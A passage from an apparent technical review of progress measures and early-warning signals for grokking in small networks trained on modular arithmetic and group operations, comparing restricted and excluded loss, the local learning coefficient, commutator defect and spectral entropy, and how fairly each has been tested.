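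To compute either loss, you need to know that the network adds angles, which determines the type of wave to keep or remove, and which frequencies it ended up using. Nanda and colleagues read the frequencies off the finished network's output weights. Both losses also use the network's outputs on unseen pairs, because the Fourier transform requires outputs for every pair, but excluded loss doesn't need the right answers to the unseen ones.

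The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies. It is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few account for almost all the weight. If five of the 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest were absent, it would be 1 − 5/56, or 0.91. Nanda and colleagues computed it for the embedding table and for the matrix that turns neuron outputs into logits. The measure requires knowing that Fourier waves are a useful way to describe the weights, but not which frequencies the network will use or how it will combine them.

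A high Gini coefficient isn't necessary for generalisation. In networks trained with weight decay on 40–90% of the addition table, the embedding's final Gini coefficient was between 0.62 and 0.80. In networks trained with 20% dropout, it was only about 0.2, although they got around 99.6% of unseen questions right.

The sum of squared weights is the simplest of the four and requires no knowledge of the algorithm.

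| Measure | What it captures | What one must know |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Performance with only the key-frequency waves | The algorithm and the finished network's key frequencies |
| Excluded loss | Training performance without those waves | The algorithm and the finished network's key frequencies |
| Gini coefficient | Concentration of the weights on a few frequencies | That Fourier waves suit the task |
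| Sum of squared weights | Overall size of the weights | Nothing about the algorithm |

### Two checkpoints with the same training loss

A small example shows how the two losses can separate checkpoints that look the same from outside. Take a task with seven possible answers, and suppose that the right answer's logit is ahead of each of the six wrong ones by the same amount, called the lead. The network then gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + 6e^(−lead)), so

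loss = ln(1 + 6e^(−lead)).

The network has a lead of 7 on its training examples at both checkpoint A and checkpoint B. At A, all of that lead comes from memorisation, while at B, half comes from memorisation and half from the Fourier terms.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead from memorisation | 7 | 3.5 |
| Lead from Fourier terms | 0 | 3.5 |
| Training loss | 0.005 | 0.005 |
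| Excluded loss | 0.005 | 0.167 |
| Restricted loss | 1.95 | 0.167 |

Training loss doesn't distinguish A from B. Removing the Fourier terms doesn't change A, but it cuts B's lead to 3.5 and raises its loss about thirtyfold. Keeping only the Fourier terms leaves A with no lead, so its restricted loss is ln 7, the loss from guessing at random.

In this example, excluded loss depends only on the memorised lead, and restricted loss only on the Fourier lead. If the Fourier terms grew while the memorised part stayed the same, excluded loss wouldn't change. A rise in excluded loss therefore means the network is relying less on memorisation, and if training loss stays flat at the same time, something else must be compensating. Nanda and Lieberum called this stage of training "interpolation" and were surprised that a network could move gradually from one solution to the other while still performing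 well. In a comment under the post, Nanda suggested that training dampens the memorising weights as the new algorithm grows, but said he hadn't looked deeply enough to be confident.

Checkpoint B may still fail on pairs it hasn't seen. Suppose that, for one such pair, the Fourier terms score the right answer 3.5 higher than every wrong one. The memorised part has nothing stored for this pair, so its scores there are arbitrary. If it adds 4 to the score of one wrong answer, that answer beats the right one by 0.5, and the network gets the pair wrong, with a loss of about 1.03.

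If weight decay then halves the memorised part without changing the Fourier terms, the wrong answer gains only 2, so the right answer leads by 1.5 and the loss drops to 0.32. Restricted loss on this pair stays at 0.167. The model's answer has changed from wrong to right, although the strength of the generalising circuit has not changed.

The real network behaved similarly. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies, accuracy during training was higher than the network's own. The network had learned to generalise before it removed the noise that was spoiling its answers, and anyone who knew the key frequencies could have removed that noise by hand.

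### Three phases of training

From the four measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
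| Gini coefficient | Fairly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is not yet relying on the key frequencies. Excluded loss then starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss drops. That drop comes during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. By then the network has a circuit that solves the task with smaller weights, so it can work without the rest.

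The Gini coefficient gives much less warning of the jump in test results, because its sharp rise comes at about the same time. It does rise gently before then, and Nanda and Lieberum point out that the embedding had visibly begun to concentrate on a few frequencies by epoch 7,000.

Nanda and Lieberum saw suggestive evidence in the sizes of the weight matrices that most of the memorising happens in the neurons. When one matrix feeds into another, doubling the first and halving the second leaves the result unchanged, and the sum of squares is smallest when the two are the same size. During memorisation, the matrices on either side of the neurons grew larger than the others, which suggests that the pressure towards small weights had little effect then. Between epochs 1,000 and 3,000, they shrank back to about the same size as the others.

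The same three phases appeared with the other four random seeds, and in each run restricted loss began to fall before the jump. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times, so the end of memorisation does not predict when the jump will come. In a two-layer network, excluded loss again rose fairly smoothly before grokking, although sudden spikes in the loss made those runs harder to interpret.

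In a network trained without weight decay, which never grokked, excluded loss did not rise. Nanda and colleagues infer that the network didn't form the generalising circuit at all. Test loss couldn't have shown this, because it stays high whether or not a network is making hidden progress. The distinction matters in practice because some networks grok late. Nanda and Lieberum's network took 60 times as long to grok with weight decay of 0.01 as with weight decay of 1.

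This comparison is limited because Nanda and colleagues show one seed. The result also depends on choosing sensible frequencies to remove, since a network that never forms the circuit has no key frequencies of its own. Still, a progress measure needs this kind of evidence, because a quantity that rose in every run, whether or not the network went on to grok, would be useless as a warning.

### Did the circuit form gradually or suddenly?

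The 2022 and 2023 accounts describe the same training run, but they date the circuit's development differently. In August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum identified four overlapping stages before the network stabilised: memorisation up to epoch 1,000, interpolation from 1,000 to 9,000, generalisation from 8,000 to 12,000, and cleaning up from 9,000 to 13,000. They took a sudden drop in their version of restricted loss during the generalisation stage as evidence that the circuit itself develops rapidly. On this reading, test loss falls slightly later because the network also has to remove the memorised solution.

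In their 2023 account, Nanda and colleagues no longer include a separate generalisation stage. They write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking, between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, and that the sudden jump happens during cleanup. But they also note that the restricted loss curve bends when grokking begins, and it is still falling during cleanup. The circuit clearly existed before the jump, but the curve doesn't show that it was finished by then.

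Part of the disagreement comes from using loss to judge how sudden a change is. With 113 possible answers, the formula from the small example becomes ln(1 + 112e^(−lead)). If the lead grows steadily from 0 to 10 in steps of 2.5, the loss falls from 4.73 to 2.32, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.005. The first step halves the loss and the last divides it by about twelve. On a logarithmic scale, which suits losses as small as the finished network's, steady growth in the lead looks like a slow start followed by a plunge in the loss.

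Nanda and colleagues also tracked the strength of each cosine in the logits, which avoids this distortion. They describe these terms as growing smoothly, though the curves bend at the boundaries between phases. The evidence therefore fits a circuit that builds up over thousands of epochs and strengthens faster around the jump.

Even in hindsight, how much warning the measures give depends on which change in the curves one treats as the signal. Excluded loss starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss drops, but the rapid fall in restricted loss that Nanda and Lieberum describe comes only about 1,000 epochs before the drop.

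Both accounts rule out one simple explanation of grokking, that the network moves randomly among parameter settings that fit the training set until it reaches one that generalises. A random search would not produce thousands of epochs of steady progress towards the same algorithm.

### The hindsight in the measures

Nobody could have computed restricted loss, as Nanda and colleagues define it, at epoch 5,000 of the main run, because the key frequencies it uses come from the weights at epoch 40,000.

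Restricted loss is bound to end up low because it is calculated using frequencies chosen after training, which are the ones the finished network uses. But that choice doesn't guarantee that restricted loss will start falling before test loss does, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the circuit forms before the jump. Choosing the frequencies afterwards is a problem only if the measure is meant to warn of the jump in advance.

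For excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues suggest a fairly simple remedy in a footnote, which is to remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn and take the highest resulting loss. Removing a frequency that the network doesn't use barely raises the loss, so the highest value comes from one that it relies on heavily. They report that the curves look broadly similar to the original ones. One could compute this version during a run without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, but one would still need to know that the network adds angles.

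Restricted loss is harder to fix because it requires choosing which frequencies to keep. One could keep the strongest frequencies at a given checkpoint, but they may not be the final ones. Nanda and Lieberum noticed frequencies 25 and 31 competing between epochs 12,000 and 14,000, after the jump had begun. Predicting the final frequencies from the random starting weights would be harder still.

Even a measure that didn't rely on hindsight would not predict when the jump will happen, because Nanda and colleagues "lack a general notion of criticality", meaning a known level at which the jump must follow. The small example suggests why such a level is hard to find. Whether checkpoint B gets an unseen question right depends on how strong the Fourier terms are and how much the leftover memorisation interferes with that question. Restricted loss measures only the strength of the Fourier terms,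 and excluded loss measures how much memorisation helps on the training examples, not how much it hurts on unseen questions.

The measures also weren't tested as forecasts in the way Howe proposes. The run without weight decay is a partial test, but one such run isn't enough to establish how often the measures would produce false alarms.

### Rebuilding the measures for group operations

The measures also work for another run of modular addition once researchers have identified that run's key frequencies. A different task may need a different algorithm, in which case researchers have to rebuild the measures, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) did for group operations in *A Toy Model of Universality*.

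A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Unlike in addition, the order usually matters. Power and colleagues had already seen grokking on this task.

The algorithm uses what mathematicians call a representation. This assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

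logit(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the highest possible score.

For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations by w_k a, and the score is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The Fourier multiplication algorithm is therefore a special case of the general algorithm, with one representation for each frequency. The mathematician Sam Marks had the initial idea for the general version, and Nanda developed it. Chughtai and colleagues then checked it against the trained weights.

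Chughtai and colleagues' main network used two representations, which they called the key representations because the logits correlated only with them. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 or −1, depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. To compute restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the neuron outputs that represent the combined operation in the key representations, which make up 17 of the 128 dimensions. For excluded loss, they removed those parts and tested the network on its training examples.

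The three phases reappeared on a much longer timescale. Memorisation lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation from 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup from 87,000 to 120,000. Excluded loss again rose during circuit formation, and test loss dropped during cleanup, after restricted loss had started to fall.

Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on seven groups, using a simple network without attention and a transformer, with four seeds each. Some of the average losses at the end of training were:

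| Task | Network | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging five objects | Without attention | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.7 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rearranging five objects | Transformer | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 17.8 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Addition modulo 113 | Without attention | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.95 | 0.007 |
| Addition modulo 113 | Transformer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.42 | 0.021 |
| Addition modulo 118 | Transformer | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.9 | 0.255 |

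Excluded loss is high in every case, so all these networks need their key representations. Restricted loss behaves as expected for rearrangements, where the filtered network does better than the complete one. For addition, the task for which Nanda first developed the measure, the filtered networks do far worse than the complete ones. The cut-off for a key representation may have missed some weak frequencies that the networks still used, or a single bad run may have dominated the average of four. Restricted loss depends on choices about what to keep and where in the network to apply the filter.

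The group experiments also show how a progress measure could mislead. In the main network, the sign representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000. The sign representation can't solve the task alone, since it only narrows the possible answers from 120 to 60. Chughtai and colleagues found that smaller networks consistently learned it early, even those that never generalised, so its appearance would have been an unreliable sign that a network was about to generalise.

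In another run, the network grokked in two stages. Test loss fell as the network removed memorised information, levelled off while a further representation developed at around epoch 100,000, and then fell again. The transition in that run therefore has no single date. The type and number of representations learned also varied across 50 seeds, so the rebuilt measures have the same hindsight problem as the originals.

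### Keeping only the Fourier basis

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, wanted progress measures for many modular operations, including polynomials such as a² + b², for which they had no exact algorithm. They therefore kept the Fourier transform but dropped the key frequencies and the angle-addition formula.

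They trained one-layer transformers modulo 97, usually on 30% of the table, and looked at the 48 frequencies in the weights. Let μ_k be the size of the cosine component at frequency k, and ν_k the size of the sine component. Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of these 96 components that are more than half as large as the largest of their kind. If five frequencies are strong and the rest negligible, FFD is about 0.10. If all are equally strong, it is 1. Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) measures the balance between cosines and sines:

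FCR = (1/48) Σ min(μ_k/ν_k, ν_k/μ_k).

It is 1 when the two are equally strong at every frequency and close to 0 when one kind dominates.

Which measure fell depended on the operation. For addition and subtraction, FFD fell while FCR stayed high. For multiplication, FCR fell while FFD stayed at 1. Both fell for ab + b, which involves both operations. On a² + ab + b², where the network reached only 34% test accuracy after training on 30% of the table, FFD didn't change, so it gave no false positive.

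Nguyen later found that for multiplication, a few key frequencies appear when one sorts the numbers by their discrete logarithms. In the usual order, those few are spread across all the frequencies, which explains why FFD stayed high. FCR still detected some structure. A general measure can therefore detect that something is happening without identifying what the network is computing.

Neither measure gives much warning. Furuta and colleagues found that the curve bent at almost the same time as accuracy levelled off. The timing also depends on the cut-off of one half in FFD's definition. With a lower cut-off, FFD for addition, subtraction and ab + b began to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100%. With a higher one, it fell too early. They chose one half after seeing these results, so FFD also relies on some hindsight, even though it requires no key frequencies.

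Furuta and colleagues also tried the original restricted loss on subtraction. This should have been easy, since subtracting b is the same as adding −b, and Nanda and Lieberum had recommended modular subtraction as a beginner's project. To see where the performance came from, Furuta and colleagues split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a residual that no single-frequency term captures.

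| Parts of the logits kept | Loss on addition | Loss on subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies only (restricted loss) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Everything except key frequencies | 5.4 | 21.9 |

The addition network needs only the key frequencies. The subtraction network needs them too, and they alone do much better than guessing, which would give a loss of 4.57. But most of its remaining performance comes from the residual, which restricted loss discards. Judged by restricted loss, its circuit would therefore seem incomplete even though the network had already grokked. The idea behind excluded loss held up better, since removing the key frequencies ruined performance on both tasks.

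In a later review of the August post, Nanda called his techniques "super specific to modular addition + Fourier stuff" and not very useful on real models. Nanda and colleagues list measures that don't depend on the task as one way to apply the approach to large networks whose mechanisms nobody can work out. Researchers could develop such measures on small networks they understand, using the known algorithm to check whether the measures track real progress.

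## Can a measure that knows nothing of the algorithm see the jump coming?

On modular arithmetic, several general-purpose measures change before test accuracy jumps. Unlike restricted loss, they don't depend on Fourier waves or key frequencies, and most need only the training examples, so anyone could compute them during training.

A change before the jump counts as a warning only if it is absent, or at least weaker, in networks that never grok. Researchers also have to set the alarm level before seeing the runs, because once ten runs have finished, it is easy to find a level that all ten crossed before the jump. Most published lead times fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

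### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the measure with the most theory behind it. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function.

Take a network whose loss is at a minimum, and consider all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε higher. Call the volume of this set V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

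V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula also contains a power of log ε.)

Suppose there are two weights and the loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100, and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ can vary freely and the set is a strip of width 2√ε. Dividing ε by 100 then divides the area by only 10, so λ is 1/2. A lower LLC means fewer weights have to be set precisely, which makes the solution simpler.

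A real network has too many weights for anyone to measure this volume directly, so researchers estimate the LLC with a random walk that starts from the checkpoint's weights. Each step moves slightly downhill on the training loss, adds random noise and includes a pull back towards the start. The estimate is then

(n / ln n) × (average training loss on the walk − training loss at the start),

where n is the number of training examples. If the solution is simple, the noise mostly pushes the weights in directions that don't matter, and the loss barely rises. With 1,000 examples, the factor n / ln n is about 145, so an average rise of 0.2 gives an LLC of 29.

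This calculation needs no held-out examples, but the analyst has to choose the step size, the strength of the pull and the length of the walk. The theory also applies only at a minimum of the loss, and in the middle of training the walk may simply move toward lower loss.

At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, participants estimated the LLC of small networks trained on modular addition. For comparison, they also trained networks on tables of random answers, which can only be memorised. The LLC grew in proportion to p in the networks that had learned to add. In the memorising networks, it grew roughly with p², in line with the number of entries to memorise, although this pattern weakened for larger tables.

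These networks had finished training, but the participants also estimated the LLC at 25 checkpoints from a training run with p = 53. They reported that it closely followed test loss, even though they computed it from training data alone. To reduce the walk's drift toward lower loss, they restricted it to directions perpendicular to the gradient.

One reader of their write-up doubted that the LLC curve marked the transition. Test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but the reader couldn't tell from the LLC when that fall began. The LLC did begin to rise more steeply, but the fall in training loss alone might explain that.

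Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained networks with p = 53 from 100 random seeds and averaged the curves. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. Progress on the training set is therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

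The peak came before the jump, so it could in principle serve as a warning. But nobody can recognise a peak until the curve has started to fall, and any single run may be much noisier than the average over 100 runs. Cullen and colleagues present the LLC as a way to study training and don't propose a rule for using it to predict the jump.

They also plotted an estimate of the total curvature of the loss, a more traditional measure. It moved closely with the LLC until grokking was over, after which the curvature rose while the LLC kept falling. The LLC therefore seems to have been little better than curvature for spotting the jump in this experiment.

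### What the theory predicts

Singular learning theory explains why a simpler solution should win. It gives each solution a free energy of approximately

n × training loss + LLC × ln n,

and favours the solution with the lower value. If two solutions fit the training set equally well, the one with the lower LLC gains a growing advantage as n increases. But n is the number of examples, which stays fixed during a grokking run, and training time doesn't appear in the formula. Cullen and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They use the theory to say which solution is preferred, and experiments to see when training moves from one to the other.

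They also derive formulas for the LLC of a network with K hidden neurons that square their inputs. The LLC is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 for the memorising solution, and K(3p − 1)/2 for the generalising solution. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in their experiment, that gives about 2,800 to 27,100 for memorising and about 80,900 for generalising. Taken at face value, the formulas predict that the LLC should rise when the network groks.

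The memorising formula treats the input weights as frozen, while the generalising formula lets all the weights vary. Cullen and colleagues add that a trained network may in effect use fewer than K neurons, which would lower its LLC in proportion. But it would have to use only about a third of the K neurons for its LLC to fall below even the top of the memorising range. The case for a falling LLC therefore rests more on the measured curves than on these formulas.

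Their experiments confirmed that the final LLC grows in proportion to both the modulus p and the network width K. At the hackathon, however, width made only a small difference. If the LLC can grow in proportion to width, a warning threshold chosen for one network may be useless for a wider one.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested the hypothesis, borrowed from the theory of chemical reaction rates, that the time between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among those, the relationship had the expected direction, but the fit was weak. On a second toy problem, even the direction depended on the method used to detect transitions.

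A strong fit wouldn't have made this a forecast either, because the change in free energy includes the LLC of the network after it has grokked. Lakkapragada computed LLCs only for the 168 runs that grokked. Comparing them with the other 332 could have shown whether the LLC behaves differently in a network that is going to grok.

### Curvature, measured by swapping two updates

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures how curved the loss is by checking whether the order of two training updates matters. One takes two small batches of training examples, A and B, and updates a copy of the weights on A and then B. One then updates a second copy on B and then A. The distance between the two results, divided by the product of the sizes of the two first steps, is the commutator defect:

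D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖).

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, g_A and g_B are the slopes of the loss on each batch at the starting point, and η is the step size.

For example, take a single weight that starts at 0, with η = 0.1. The loss on batch A is (x − 1)²/2, and the loss on batch B is 3(x + 1)²/2. Updating on A first moves the weight to 0.1, and then updating on B moves it to −0.23. Updating on B first moves it to −0.3, and then updating on A moves it to −0.17. The results differ by 0.06, and the first steps have sizes 0.1 and 0.3, so D = 0.06/(0.1 × 0.3) = 2. If both losses were straight lines, the order would make no difference and D would be 0.

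If both slopes in the example were half as steep and the curvature stayed the same, D would double to 4. A rise in the defect can therefore mean that the loss has become more curved, or that the slopes have become shallower relative to the curvature, which could happen once a network has memorised its training set.

Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, and the models grokked four of them. The defect counts as a warning once it exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. In all 12 runs on those four operations at the standard learning rate, the warning came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. Average grokking times ranged from about 1,900 to 3,400 steps, so the lead time was a substantial part of the run.

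The other two operations never grokked, though their defect grew 30- to 50-fold, well past the tenfold condition. A rule based on relative growth alone would therefore have raised false alarms. The defect was 10 to 1,000 times higher in the operations that grokked, so a higher alarm level might separate the two groups. But somebody would have to choose that level without looking at these runs and then test it on new ones. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

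Xu's follow-up study applied the same alarm rule to two language-like tasks, where the rise wasn't always detectable. One network grokked at step 2,500 without ever setting off the alarm. The study is still a stronger test of the rule than the original, because the alarm level came from the earlier work on arithmetic.

The follow-up also shows that an early alarm may not help predict when the jump will come. On SCAN, a task that involves translating written commands into sequences of actions, two networks with the same learning rate both triggered the alarm at step 2,000, but one grokked at step 14,000 and the other at step 27,000.

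Xu did find that on the arithmetic tasks, lead time grows roughly as grokking time to the power 1.27, so slower runs give proportionally more warning. At the lowest learning rate, the defect rose sharply within the first 5% of training. But calculating the lead time from this law requires knowing the grokking time, which is what a forecaster wants to predict.

Xu also intervened in training. Blocking movement at right angles to the main path of the weights prevented grokking, while boosting the defect had no effect. These results suggest that the defect accompanies something necessary for grokking, but that raising it isn't enough to cause the jump.

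### Spectral entropy

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tracks how widely a network's activity spreads over the directions available to it. Every 200 steps, one runs 512 training examples through the network and records the 128 numbers that the last layer before the output produces for each. One then splits the variation among these numbers into 128 independent directions and calculates the share p_k that lies along each one. With d = 128, the normalised spectral entropy is

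H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d.

The measure is 1 if the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it lies along a single one. In the paper's addition runs, it fell from about 0.78, equivalent to an even spread over 44 directions, to about 0.61, equivalent to an even spread over 19.

The paper gives 0.609 as a critical threshold and says that entropy always crosses it before grokking, by 1,020 steps on average. However, the threshold is the average entropy of ten networks at the moment they grokked, so nobody could have known it before those runs finished. The threshold also can't give a reliable early warning, because entropy falls steadily and a network that groks at a higher-than-average entropy crosses the average only afterwards. In five repeat runs, entropy at the jump was 0.555, 0.607, 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654, so three of the five had not yet reached 0.609.

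The figure of 1,020 steps better fits a second rule, which looks for a fall of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. This rule gave a signal before the jump in all ten addition runs, but in only five of the ten runs on combining rearrangements of five objects, a task that networks grok much sooner.

The threshold also varies by task. It was 0.605 for addition in a separate set of runs, 0.589 for multiplication and subtraction, and 0.655 for the rearrangements. A rearrangement network monitored with the addition threshold would typically grok before the measure crossed it. The paper recommends using a short pilot run to find the threshold for a new task, but the threshold can't be found until the pilot groks.

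### The entropy forecast

The same paper turns entropy into a forecast of the remaining time:

steps to go = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

The formula predicts a jump in about 9,700 steps at an entropy of 0.75 and in about 4,700 steps at 0.70. The 95% margin is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so at 0.70 the predicted range includes an immediate jump.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse* tests the formula by fitting it to nine runs and predicting the tenth. This is better than testing it on the runs used for the fit, but the headline average error of 3.2% is easy to achieve because the predictions were made one step before the jump. The paper measures error as a share of the whole grokking time, so a rule that always predicts a jump at the next step would have an error close to zero at that point.

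The mean warning of 12,370 steps is more impressive, even though it relies on hindsight. For comparison, the average grokking time in the five repeat runs was 14,260 steps. A forecaster who predicted that average for every run before training started would have been within 20%, the paper's standard for an accurate forecast, on two of the five.

All ten runs in the forecasting test grokked, so the test couldn't reveal any false alarms. Another experiment in the paper revealed one, in a simpler network without attention that memorised its training set for addition modulo 41. The network's entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

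The measure did better in an experiment that slowed the fall in entropy by mixing the network's internal representations of different examples. Of 30 networks, 28 grokked within 50,000 steps, and the other two stayed above the threshold. Staying above the threshold may therefore be a more reliable sign that a network won't grok than crossing it is a sign that it will.

The paper uses knowledge of the algorithm to explain the false alarm. It measures how closely the main directions of activity match Fourier waves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was about 0.6 in transformers that had grokked and never rose above about 0.05 in the network that failed. Entropy could be used to detect that both had concentrated their activity in a few directions, but the Fourier measure was needed to show that only the transformers' directions were useful.

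### Synergy, coverage and wobbles in the loss

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, use a quantity called O-information to study how much information neurons carry jointly. It is negative when a group is mainly synergistic, meaning that its members are informative only in combination, and positive when they mostly repeat each other. For example, take two random bits and a third that is 1 only when the first two differ. Any two of the three determine the remaining one, but no single bit gives any information about another, and their O-information is −1. Three copies of the same random bit have an O-information of +1.

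Clauw and colleagues sorted 250 neurons into ten groups to make the calculation manageable, then searched the combinations of groups for the most synergistic one. Networks learning addition modulo 97 with weight decay of 0.1 or 2 showed an early peak in synergy, and they grokked. With weight decay of 10 or 50, synergy stayed lower and the networks never grokked.

These runs include failures, but the failures had very different settings from the successes, so anyone who knew the weight decay could have told the two apart without measuring synergy. Clauw and colleagues don't set a minimum height for a peak, and they say their hypothesis needs more models and statistical tests.

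The magnitude-potential ratio from *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* compares how well a training example is surrounded by others with the same answer to how well it is surrounded by the whole training set. The calculation uses distances between the network's logits and gives less weight to examples that are crowded together. On addition modulo 37, the average ratio for the training examples rose before validation accuracy did. However, the researchers chose the distance scale mainly by trial and error, and they identified the rise on a finished curve rather than with a threshold set in advance. The overall size of the weights gave a slightly earlier signal on the same run, so the ratio has no demonstrated advantage as a warning yet.

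An older proposal, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), uses only the training loss. It analyses how strongly the loss oscillates early in training, in the hope of stopping runs that will not grok. It aims to predict whether a network will grok, but not when. According to the paper, either more or less oscillation could turn out to be a sign of grokking, so one would have to learn from completed runs which one predicts it.

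### How much of this evidence is retrospective?

In their survey, Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective. They include those using the LLC, even on language models, and write that nobody has yet shown it predicting a transition before it occurs. They argue that early-warning signals need prospective tests before they can be considered reliable.

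The measures in this section can be computed before training ends, but the evidence for them is mostly retrospective, because researchers chose the signals, the alarm levels or the lead times after seeing how the runs ended.

| Measure | Reported lead on modular tasks | How researchers set the alarm level | Runs that never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | Peak before the jump | No level set | 332, without LLC estimates |
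| Commutator defect | 600–1,600 steps | Above 20 and ten times the starting level, later reused on new tasks | Two operations, with 30- to 50-fold growth |
| Entropy threshold | 1,020 steps claimed, but some runs cross after the jump | Average entropy at the jump | One simpler network, which gave a false alarm |
| Synergy | Early peak | No level set | Networks with extreme settings, which had lower synergy |
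| Magnitude-potential ratio | Rise before the jump | No level set | None in the addition experiment |

Three studies come closer to what Barez and colleagues ask for. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* tests its detector on held-out random seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, and reports both lead time and false-alarm rate. Lower alarm thresholds gave earlier warnings but more false alarms, while higher ones missed some transitions or caught them late. Lead time is therefore hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because making the alarm more sensitive can usually lengthen it.

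*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* fixed its rules for detecting a signal before running the experiments. It first compared different ways of reading the signal at p = 97, then tested whether the result held in new networks trained at p = 59 and p = 113. On modular multiplication, the signal appeared earlier with the numbers arranged by their discrete logarithms than in their natural order. Knowing something about the task can therefore make a signal visible sooner, even without knowing the network's full algorithm.

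Howe ran the largest test, on 466 grokking runs from two domains, modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. Howe set alarm levels on one group of runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of the runs that never grokked, and scored the alarms on other runs. For digit recognition, a combination of signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. In a preregistered test on new runs, the warning was 18,000 steps. Forecasting grokking is therefore possible in some settings, though Howe chose the signals with a mechanism in mind.

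On the arithmetic runs, no forecaster met the 5% limit. Some of these networks had built the relevant internal structure but were blocked from generalising, and they showed more signs of progress than the successful networks did before their jump. Such networks are the hardest kind of case for any measure that tracks the growth of structure, because they do have the structure.

Howe also tested a spectral measure that needed no labels. It gave 34,200 steps of warning in the first round of validation but failed on fresh runs. It raised false alarms in networks that couldn't generalise, and much of its apparent success came from detecting which runs the experimenter had modified. The measures in the table have not been through a second round of testing like this.

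### What a fair test would require

A fair test would fix every choice before the test runs begin, including the alarm level, the definition of the jump, and less obvious settings such as the length of the random walk used to estimate the LLC. Researchers could base these choices on earlier runs, provided they excluded those runs from the final score.

The test would then need several kinds of network that don't grok. Howe distinguishes runs that would have grokked with more time, runs that learned the wrong structure, and runs that the experimenter set up so they can't succeed. An alarm in the first kind may be correct but early, so a fair test would score those runs separately. In modular addition, the last kind is easy to create with the random tables from the 2023 hackathon. Their training examples look like those of an addition task, and a network can memorise them, but the tables contain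 no rule that would let it answer unseen questions.

The most useful failed runs would have the same settings as the successful ones, so that a forecaster couldn't use weight decay or the amount of data to tell them apart. Lakkapragada's 500 networks suggest that such a set could be collected, since all of them trained on 40% of the same addition table and only 168 grokked. One could estimate the LLC in every run shortly after memorisation and check whether it distinguishes those 168 from the other 332.

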